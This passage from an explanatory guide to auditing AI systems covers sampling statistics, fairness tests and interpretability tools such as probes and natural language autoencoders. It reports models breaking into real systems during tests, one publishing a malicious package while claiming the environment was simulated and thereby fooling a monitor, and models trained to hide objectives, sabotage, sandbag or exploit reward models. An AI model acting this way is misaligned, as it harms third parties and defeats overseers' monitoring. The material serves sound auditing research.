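These calculations also assume that the cases are independent. An auditor might save time by picking ten days at random and reviewing 30 applications from each. But a software fault can affect a whole day's applications, so 30 from one day provide less information than 30 from different days. Stevenson gives a correction called the design effect:

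D = 1 + (b − 1) × ρ

Here b is the number of cases from each day, and ρ measures how alike cases from the same day are, from 0 (no more alike than any other cases) to 1 (identical). If ρ is 0.1, D is 3.9, so the 300 applications give about as much information as 77 independent ones. If none of them contains a mistake, the limit is roughly 4% instead of 1%. The same problem arises if an auditor tests a language model with 30 rewordings of each of ten questions and counts them as 300 cases.

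### Correcting for reviewers' mistakes

Reviewers overlook some wrong incomes and flag some correct ones. Their sensitivity is the share of real mistakes they flag, and their false-alarm rate is the share of correct decisions they flag. The share of all decisions they flag is then:

flagged share = sensitivity × p + false-alarm rate × (1 − p)

*Substantiating freedom from parasitic infection by combining transmission model predictions* uses this relationship for medical tests that sometimes give the wrong result. An auditor can solve it for p. Suppose the reviewers have a sensitivity of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 2%, and they flag 36 of 1,000 random decisions:

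p = (0.036 − 0.02) / (0.80 − 0.02) ≈ 2.1%

The reviewers probably caught about 16 real mistakes, missed four and flagged 20 correct decisions. More than half the flagged cases were therefore false alarms, even though the reviewers flagged only about 2% of the correct decisions.

The estimate depends heavily on the false-alarm rate. If that rate were 1%, p would be 3.3%, and if it were 3%, p would be 0.8%. The auditor therefore has to measure the rate by giving the reviewers several hundred applications known to be correct, without telling them which ones. Having a more careful reviewer recheck everything flagged removes most false alarms but doesn't recover the missed cases. If reviewers with 80% sensitivity find nothing in 300 applications, the limit from the rule of three rises from 1% to 1.25%.

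Sensitivity can also vary with the evidence a reviewer sees, especially if the reviewer is a language model. Anthropic tested whether one of its monitoring programs built on Claude Opus 4.8 would have caught the three break-ins that the company had re-run with changed evidence. Anthropic found that the program flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because it accepted the model's written claim that everything was simulated. The share rose to about 50% when the researchers removed the model's reasoning and left only its actions, the user's messages and the tool results.

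Removing the reasoning would have been a mistake with the unreleased research model. The program caught that attack largely because the model's reasoning described the harm, and the rest of the transcript gave little sign of it. An auditor who uses a language model as a reviewer should therefore run it on transcripts both with and without the reasoning, and measure its errors separately for each.

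### Cases that nobody investigated

Suppose the lender's staff investigate an application only when someone complains. In one year they look into 600 complaints and find 90 wrong incomes. The 15% rate applies only to the complaints, and nobody knows how many of the other 39,400 decisions are wrong. Researchers call this the problem of selective labels, in which whatever prompts an investigation also determines which cases have a known answer.

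The missing cases may also differ from the known ones. An applicant whose income the agent understated may be refused a loan and complain, but one whose income it overstated may get a loan they can't afford and say nothing. If the lender trained a program on the investigated cases to find more mistakes, the program would mostly find understated incomes.

The auditor can estimate how many mistakes remain among the uninvestigated decisions by checking a random sample of them. If 4 of 400 have a wrong income, the estimated rate is 1%, which implies about 394 mistakes among the 39,400. The 95% interval is wide, from about 110 to 1,000. Even so, complaints probably uncovered fewer than half of the mistakes, and perhaps fewer than a tenth.

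A random sample of past decisions can't show whether applicants the lender refused would have repaid, because the lender never gave them a loan. To find out how well the score predicts repayment below the pass mark, the lender would have to lend to a small random share of the people who narrowly failed, and accept that some of them will default.

### Stopping as soon as the evidence is clear

All these formulas set the sample size in advance. An auditor who has to query a vendor's system, and perhaps pay for each query, would prefer to stop as soon as the answer is clear. But repeating an ordinary statistical test as the results come in isn't safe, because each check adds another chance of a false alarm. Ten evenly spaced checks, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, raise the overall risk to about 19%.

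Sequential tests allow for this. Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026), in *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, designed one to check whether a model's rates for men and women differ by more than five percentage points. After each query, the auditor calculates:

Λ = ln(best fit with a gap above five points / best fit with a gap of five points or less)

"Best fit" means the highest probability of the answers so far under any pair of rates, one for men and one for women. If the larger gap fits at least 16 times better (Λ ≥ 2.77), the auditor reports a violation. If the smaller gap fits at least 4.75 times better (Λ ≤ −1.56), the auditor reports compliance. Otherwise the auditor sends another query, up to 4,000 in total.

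Pitsiorlas and colleagues tested the method on small neural networks that predict whether someone earns more than $50,000. They used two sets of US census records, Adult and a newer one from California, and two networks for each. One test compared the share of men the network classed as high earners with the share of women. The other made the same comparison only among people who really were high earners. They ran each audit 20 times, and the auditor saw only the yes-or-no predictions.

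| Data and people compared | True gap (points) | Average queries | Right | Inconclusive | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, everyone | 17 | 191–215 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| California, everyone | 9 | 2,349–2,412 | 70–75% | 25–30% | 0% |
| Adult, high earners | 7.5–8.2 | 2,492–2,751 | 20–30% | 70–80% | 0% |
| California, high earners | 0.9–2.0 | 1,257–2,711 | 70–90% | 0–30% | 0–10% |

The method saved most of the queries when the gap was far above five points, but often ended without an answer when the gap was close to five. A fixed sample of up to 4,000 was right 95% to 100% of the time. That comparison is unfair for the high earners in Adult. There were only 3,362 of them, so the fixed sample included them all, and it could not be wrong because the researchers had calculated the true gap from the same people.

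When the auditor could see the number the network computes just before its prediction, the average for everyone in California fell to about 700 queries. But the test then compared the average of that number for men and for women, not the decisions they received, so the gain is not directly comparable with Goyal, Cen and Ho's finding that deeper access added little to a fairness audit.

The test assumes that the auditor draws people at random from a fixed pool, and its result applies only to that pool. The auditor must also know each person's sex and, to compare high earners, each person's real income. Pitsiorlas and colleagues borrowed the stopping limits from a simpler test and do not claim that they guarantee a particular error rate. An auditor who needs such a guarantee would first have to simulate the method on models with known gaps.

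### Choosing the most informative queries

An auditor can also choose each query based on earlier answers. *Audit Me If You Can* (Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues, 2026) presents one such method, Bounded Active Fairness Auditing (BAFA), which measures whether a model ranks cases equally well for two groups. For a hate-speech detector, the measure is the AUROC for comments about one group minus the AUROC for comments about the other.

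BAFA starts with a small stratified sample. It then trains two small language models. Both must reproduce the scores seen so far, but one is trained to make the gap between the groups as large as possible and the other to make it as small as possible. The true gap should lie between these two values. BAFA then queries the audited system on the cases where the two models disagree most, because those answers should narrow the range fastest, and retrains both models.

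The researchers tried it on a hate-speech detector in which they had planted a large gap of about 0.14, and on GPT-4.1-mini, which had to infer people's occupations from short biographies. The table shows the number of queries needed to bring the average error over 20 audits below a target.

| Audited model | Target error | BAFA | Stratified random sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate-speech detector with planted bias | 0.02 | 144 | 5,956 |
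| Hate-speech detector with planted bias | 0.05 | 80 | 452 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.02 | 340 | 1,748 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.05 | 148 | 212 |

The first row shows a 41-fold reduction in queries, but the figure of 5,956 is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 1,268 to 7,652. On GPT-4.1-mini the reduction was about fivefold, and BAFA did worse than random sampling for roughly the first 100 queries. The looser target is not very informative for that model, because its true gaps were only 0.02 to 0.045 and an auditor could have met the target by guessing zero without sending any queries.

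BAFA requires scores rather than yes-or-no answers, and a pool of cases for which the auditor already knows the correct answers and groups. It also assumes that the small models can imitate the audited one. The range contained the true gap more than 95% of the time on the hate-speech detector, but less often on GPT-4.1-mini, which is built differently. Hartmann and colleagues therefore warn against treating the range as a guarantee in such cases. A real auditor would still have to rely on it because, unlike the researchers, they wouldn't know the true gap and couldn't see when the error fell below the target.

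The lender's auditor may not need either method, because they can compare approval rates using past decisions alone. The methods are more useful to an outsider who can only query a system, or to someone who must repeat the audit after every update.

### Anthropic's search of its transcripts

In July 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 runs of its own cybersecurity tests. In six runs, which it counted as three incidents, a model had broken into real systems. The two affected organisations that Anthropic initially managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins, so waiting for complaints would not have revealed them.

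According to Anthropic, the AI agent that carried out the search missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Staff discovered the gap in August while collecting transcripts for METR. The missed runs contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. No review of the 141,006 runs could have found it. A random check of the runs the search left out might have exposed the problem sooner, just as METR's sample of 100 messages exposed a gap in OpenAI's records.

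Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. A first stage selected 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, with signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. Claude then reviewed these. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

Random sampling would have been a poor way to find these four incidents, which comprise seven runs. If Claude had reviewed 9.2 million transcripts chosen at random, it would have had about a 13% chance of seeing at least one of the seven. For a 95% chance, it would have had to review about 167 million.

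The search can show that incidents happened, but its finding that there were no others is less certain. The first stage could have missed an attack that left no recognisable address in the transcript, and the second could have misjudged one, as the monitoring program did with Mythos 5. Finding the four known incidents again is weak evidence that the search missed nothing. A search that finds only half of all incidents would find all four about 6% of the time, and Anthropic already knew about these when it designed the wider search.

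A random sample, by contrast, can show that misconduct of any recognisable kind is uncommon, but it can't rule out a few cases. Suppose Anthropic drew 3,000 transcripts at random from the 472 million that the first stage set aside, and careful reviewers found no serious misconduct. Anthropic could then say, with 95% confidence, that the rate of serious misconduct among the 472 million was below 0.1%. That limit would cover every kind the reviewers could recognise, including kinds that leave no sign of internet access. But 0.1% of 472 million is 472,000 transcripts, so the sample could not rule out a few more break-ins.

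An auditor can test a search by planting altered copies of known incidents among the records and counting how many the search finds. If it finds 57 of 60, its sensitivity to incidents like those is about 95%. The planted copies can only resemble known attacks, so the search might still miss an unfamiliar kind.

### Failures that depend on a rare condition

Some failures are rare because the condition that triggers them is rare:

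failure rate = chance of the condition × chance of failure when it occurs

Suppose the lender's agent always misreads a payslip that covers two jobs in two currencies, and one applicant in 50,000 has such a payslip. A random sample of 300 applications would have about a 0.6% chance of including one. An auditor who thought of this case could write such a payslip and find the fault in a single run.

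Mythos 5's break-in followed this pattern. Beforehand, Anthropic had never tested the model on a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no intended solution within its permitted limits. When Anthropic's researchers later built a simulated exercise of this kind, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs. Running more of the earlier tests would not have revealed this behavior, because none of them included that combination.

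A single test under the right condition can therefore provide as much evidence as thousands of ordinary ones. Kaur describes a hypothetical attack that succeeds 90% of the time against an unsafe model and 10% of the time against a safe one. One failed attempt is then as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 ordinary prompts that produce no harm, in a test to distinguish a harm rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05%. But an attack that works equally well on safe and unsafe models provides no evidence either way, however often it succeeds.

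The hard part is thinking of which conditions to test. Past failures, complaints and the designers' worries suggest some. An auditor can also test combinations of unusual features that appeared only separately in past applications. A sample of past decisions can't include a condition that has not yet arisen, such as the 2024 date that made some models write insecure code. In theory, a model can contain hidden behaviour that no feasible set of queries would reveal.

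## Looking inside the model when access allows

A model that misbehaves only under a rare condition must detect that condition in its activations. An auditor with white-box access can look for signs of this detection instead of waiting for the condition to arise. The auditor needs the same access to test the lender's claim that its scoring network does not infer where applicants live.

### Probes

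To look for neighbourhood information with a probe, a small classifier trained on activations, the auditor runs several thousand past applications through the scoring network, saves the activations of one layer, and labels each set with the applicant's area, poor or rich. Training then finds a weight for each activation:

probability of a poor area = σ(w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b)

The h's are the activations, training adjusts the w's and b, and σ converts any total into a number between 0 and 1. The auditor then tests the probe on new applicants. If half of them live in poor areas and the probe is right 80% of the time, the activations carry information about the area.

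The probe's 80% accuracy may reveal little about the network, because the network's six inputs include income, which differs between areas. The auditor should compare the probe with a classifier trained on the six inputs alone, as in a test for proxies. If that classifier also reaches 80%, the network may only have passed along information already in its inputs. If the probe does much better, the network has combined the inputs in a way that makes the area easier to predict.

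### Information that the model does not use

Even a perfect probe cannot show that the network uses the information it detects. For example, two simplified networks could both have the internal values h₁, which is monthly income in hundreds of euros, and h₂, which is 1 for a poor area and 0 for a rich one.

network A: score = 2h₁ + 12

network B: score = 2h₁ − 5h₂ + 17

The refused applicant earns €2,150 and, in this example, lives in a poor area.

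| Network | Probe's result | Score | Score after the auditor sets h₂ to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Poor area | 55 | 55 |
| B | Poor area | 55 | 60 |

The probe gives the same result for both networks, but only network B uses the area, which led it to deny her the loan. Setting h₂ to 0 is an intervention, in which the auditor changes an activation, lets the rest of the computation run, and compares the outputs. Like changing a document, this tests whether the output depends on what was changed, which here is a value inside the model.

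Interventions can mislead too. If a network stores the area in several places, changing it in one may leave the score unchanged, just as removing one of two payslips did. The edited value may also carry other information, such as income, and changing that could be what moved the score. The auditor can use a second probe to check that the edit didn't change the income information, and can compare the edit's effect with that of random changes of the same size. Very large edits are weak evidence because they produce activations that no real application would.

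### Attribution graphs

A probe finds only the concept the auditor trained it to find. An attribution graph traces how many concepts contributed to one output. It usually starts with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites each set of activations as a sum of learned features:

activations ≈ strength₁ × direction₁ + strength₂ × direction₂ + …

There are many features, but only a few have a strength above zero at any one point in a text. Researchers, or another language model, label each feature by reading the passages where it is strongest. The graph then estimates the effect of each feature on the output:

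effect ≈ strength × change in the output per unit of strength

If a feature for short employment has a strength of 2, and each extra unit of strength lowers the score by 3.5 points, its estimated effect is −7 points. The same calculation between features in different layers gives the arrows of the graph.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) uses such a graph to explain a false report by Claude Opus 4.6. A user had asked the model to solve an arithmetic problem with a tool. The answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. In the graph, a feature for "ends in 91" was active while the model read the question, and it outweighed a feature for "ends in 92" on the tool's result. The model had apparently worked out the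 answer before it called the tool.

The effects estimated in an attribution graph are for small changes, and a large change may have a different effect. An auditor should therefore test the graph's important arrows by altering the features and running the model again. The features' labels may also be wrong, and some concepts may have no feature. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) says that sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs "don't speak for themselves" because their output is still complex.

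### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes activations in prose. It consists of two language models, which start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives the activations at one position in a text and writes a description. The reconstructor receives only the description and tries to recover the original numbers. Training rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that let the reconstructor get close, and adjusts the reconstructor to get closer. The usual measure of success is:

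share of variance explained = 1 − (average squared error / average squared distance from the mean activation)

The NLAs that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues evaluated captured 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations. They did not necessarily explain the same share of model behaviour, because a description could capture most of that variation and omit the part that determined the answer.

The training does not require the description to be true. Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a sentence can contain enough information to identify an activation and still explain it wrongly. For example, if the verbalizer writes "late payment" whenever the activations encode a northern address, and the reconstructor learns to turn that phrase back into the right numbers, the reconstruction is perfect even though the description is false.

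Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, which suggests that the information lies in the meaning of the text and not in odd wording. But these tests can miss false claims, since a false mention of "late payment" would still be false in French and might help reconstruction just as much. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) makes the related point that a good score for a whole description does not show that each claim in it is faithful.

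NLA descriptions also contain invented details. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description included a specific source that the passage did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about general themes were more reliable than those about names or quotations, and that true claims were more likely to recur at neighbouring positions. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Chen (2026) found that, on other models, standard training made descriptions more useful for predicting behaviour but also added more unsupported details. A different training signal kept the gain and slowed the growth in errors. An auditor can check claims about the text against the text itself, but cannot check claims about what the model suspected in this way.

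An NLA requires far more computation than a probe, which needs only one multiplication per activation. Training an NLA for a model with 27 billion parameters took a day and a half on 16 high-end graphics chips, after a preparatory stage. The verbalizer then writes about 500 word fragments for each position it describes, so describing every position in a 20,000-fragment loan application would produce ten million fragments. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider full coverage impractical beyond about 10,000 positions.

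### Editing a description to change the model

An NLA also offers a way to intervene. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it". At the end of that line, the NLA's description mentioned a rabbit, which suggested that the model had already planned its rhyme. They replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" in the description, along with related words, and ran both versions through the reconstructor. The difference between the two results, Δ, gave them a direction in which to push the model:

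new activations = old activations + α × |old activations| × Δ / |Δ|

The vertical bars mean the length of a list of numbers, and α sets the strength of the push. With a strong enough push, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit" and most often chose "mouse" or "house". The edit worked only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd. Replacing the activations outright had no effect on Opus 4.6, perhaps because the plan was also present at other positions or layers.

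Another experiment gives better evidence because the edit did not name the new output. The system's instructions contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for an odd number. Opus 4.6 usually gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and pushed the model in that direction, it gave odd numbers more often than after a random push. However, the original behaviour depended on the size of the reward, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

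### A model with a hidden objective

Auditing games test whether such methods help an investigator who does not know what to look for. In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit the errors of reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. As Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe it, the model first learned from invented documents about a fictional Oxford paper. The paper listed 52 biases of reward models, such as scoring recipes higher when they include chocolate and scoring answers lower when they advise seeing a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal why.

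*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that four teams investigated a model without knowing its hidden objective, and three found it. The successful teams had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only send queries. The methods that worked included examining sparse-autoencoder features, searching the training data and using unusual prompts. One such prompt made the model write the user's next message instead of its own answer, which can reveal what it has learned to hide as an assistant.

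The result shows that wider access helps, but not that internal tools alone do, because the winners also had the documents. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, from July 2025, reports that an AI agent with chat, data and interpretability tools solved the same game in 13% of runs and tended to fixate on its early hypotheses. Agents could succeed with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same documents as the model, but failed with one trained on other text. The autoencoder may therefore have helped partly by letting agents search for revealing training documents.

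Fraser-Taliente and colleagues removed this advantage by training their tools on general text. Agents with an NLA could then find the hidden objective without the training data, while sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. This is the best result for internal tools in any of these games, but an NLA trained on a later layer did not reveal the objective, and a real auditor would not know which layer to choose. The NLA also added nothing when agents could search the early training documents directly; they found the Oxford paper almost at once.

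### Internal tools compared with good questioning

Testing on a single model is narrow, so Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench from 56 versions of the open-weight model Llama 3.3 70B. They trained each version to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests, and then trained it not to confess. An AI investigator running on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model 16 times with each set of tools. It succeeded if any of its ten final guesses about the behaviour was right.

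| Addition to ordinary chat | Success |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| A helper model that writes many raw texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| A helper that gets the model to write users' messages | 53.2% |
| A helper that writes openings for the model's answers | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Activations pushed towards honesty | 22.3% |

Good questioning worked clearly better than the internal tools, although a supplier's chat window may not allow the questioning techniques. Internal tools raised the investigator's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models, which had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confession. On models with the stronger training against confession, the investigator did slightly worse with internal tools than with chat alone.

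Part of the problem was the investigator. One sparse autoencoder revealed features for competitive-programming formats in a model that cheated on programming tests, but the investigator kept asking general questions about coding. Pushing a model towards honesty often made it report faults it did not have, and the investigator wasted time pursuing them. In one case, adding a sparse autoencoder raised detection of a bias against AI regulation from 1 of 16 runs to 8, but two of the questioning techniques reached 15.

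How researchers plant a behaviour also affects how well internal methods find it. In *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026), Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues used seven kinds of training to give small models harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. They matched the strength of each quirk across the kinds of training, then tried to detect the quirks with four internal methods. Success varied widely, and was often lowest when they had mixed the quirk into the model's original training, which is closer to how real faults arise. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), three internal tools helped an investigator find a planted racial bias in medical models, but altering the activations made an age bias harder to find.

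Questioning a model can be enough when it does not hide its behaviour. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) gave a researcher five models, three of them trained to sabotage Anthropic's work. The researcher used an auditing agent and behavioural tests to classify all five correctly within two hours. The agent's own reports and scores exposed only one saboteur, because clear evidence in individual transcripts got lost among thousands of other transcripts.

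Black-box access is less likely to be enough when a model deliberately underperforms, which researchers call sandbagging. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a game in which black-box access was not enough to identify such models. The UK's AI Security Institute found probes and sparse autoencoders useful for detecting sandbagging, but fragile and easily thrown off.

### Explaining ordinary behaviour

If the refused applicant's address affected the agent's summary, the cause was already in the documents, not in a planted secret. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested internal tools on this kind of ordinary behaviour. Three of the paper's four authors had also helped develop NLAs.

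In one case, the open-weight model Gemma-3-27B gave the wrong range for a function in 26 of 30 explanations of a short program. When the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30. They collected thousands of such experiments, at roughly one to two dollars per investigation. They then asked Claude Opus 4.8 to read a transcript and predict whether a given edit would change the behaviour, first without tools and then with an NLA, a sparse autoencoder, or an activation oracle (a model that answers questions about activations).

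None of the tools improved the predictions. On 1,294 test cases, they changed the AUROC by −0.012 to +0.004, depending on the setting, and every confidence interval included zero. The tools' output usually mentioned both the cause and the behaviour but not the link between them. The NLA's text explicitly stated the causal relationship for only 0.6% of the edits that changed a behaviour.

Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the same tools do better in auditing games because a planted secret can show up in the activations when it appears nowhere in the prompt. The cause of ordinary behaviour is already in the prompt, so finding it in the activations adds little. If an NLA's output included the applicant's address while the agent was reading her payslip, the auditor would learn only that the agent was reading it.

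The test did not include attribution graphs or allow interventions, which would have come close to running the experiment itself. It also covered only behaviour that an edit to the prompt can explain. Where such an edit is possible, as with the address, the auditor should make it. Internal tools would be most valuable for questions that no edit can settle, such as whether a model doubted something it had written.

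### Anthropic's readings of Mythos 5

After Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on the real internet while writing that everything was simulated, Anthropic used an NLA and the template lens to look for signs that the model doubted this without saying so. The template lens measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation that precedes a given word in a large body of text.

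Activations associated with words such as "probably" and "perhaps" were elevated at 11.6% of positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2% in a matched control. The model's reasoning explicitly called the environment simulated for 234 actions. For 44 of these (19%), the NLA's description indicated that the environment was real, although the surrounding text expressed no doubt that it was simulated.

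The control makes the first result easier to interpret, but the difference is small and all the positions come from one transcript. The figure of 44 also needs to be compared with the figure from a run that really was simulated, because NLAs produce false claims and might describe a fake system as real just as often. The word "real" is also ambiguous. According to one description, the agent had confirmed that a real payment page had loaded, which could just mean that the page worked.

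Anthropic also applied the NLA to follow-up answers in which Mythos 5 called its actions harmless. In 103 of 2,430 answers (4%), the NLA's descriptions repeatedly suggested rationalisation, with phrases such as "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic says this phrase may simply describe the text, since the model was writing an argument that its situation was simulated.

For the unreleased research model, Anthropic found the same signal in 10 of 210 answers in which the model said it would not attack real targets but continued anyway. It found no reliable signal in answers where the model accepted that the targets were real and stopped. That comparison is weak if it used only the 15 remaining answers to the same question, because a sample of 15 would contain no signal about half the time even if the rate were still 10 in 210.

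Anthropic called the internal evidence on Mythos 5 inconclusive on its own and only weakly suggestive. As with resampling, Anthropic gave more weight to what the model wrote, partly because internal readings depend on technical choices and leave more room for interpretation. This is easier to defend for internal readings than for resampling, because resampling measures what the model does. Even if the activations did represent doubt, that doubt may not have affected the attack. To find out, researchers would have to strengthen or weaken the doubt and see whether the model's actions changed.

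### The case for and against internal methods

The optimistic case rests on discoveries that researchers later confirmed by other means. For example, early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. NLA descriptions mentioned Russian well before the answer began, which led the researchers to suspect faulty training examples. They then found examples in which the prompt had been translated but the answer had not.

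Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used NLAs to measure how often Opus 4.6 suspected a test. The descriptions indicated suspicion in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations. In seven of those 10, the model never wrote that it suspected a test. The measure generally fell when the researchers made the prompts more realistic, and rose when they pushed the activations towards awareness of being tested. It is useful for comparing conditions but not as an absolute rate. On one evaluation, for example, it detected suspicion less often than the model openly expressed it.

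Sceptics can reply that a good guess would often have worked as well as the NLA. Karvonen and colleagues described four behaviours from the NLA research, including the language switching, to two older Claude models and asked for likely causes. For every behaviour, the models' first three guesses included the NLA's suggested cause in at least 60% of attempts. An investigator still has to choose between the guesses, and the tools did not help with that in the prediction test.

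Both sides have evidence because they are judging different uses. Internal methods have done best at searching for content that is absent from the text, such as a concealed objective or an unspoken suspicion, and worst at explaining individual ordinary decisions. In the lender's system, the scoring network suits internal methods better than the agent does because it is far smaller than a language model. An auditor with its weights could probe every layer for the applicant's neighbourhood, alter whatever value the probe found, and recalculate the scores of all 40,000 applicants.
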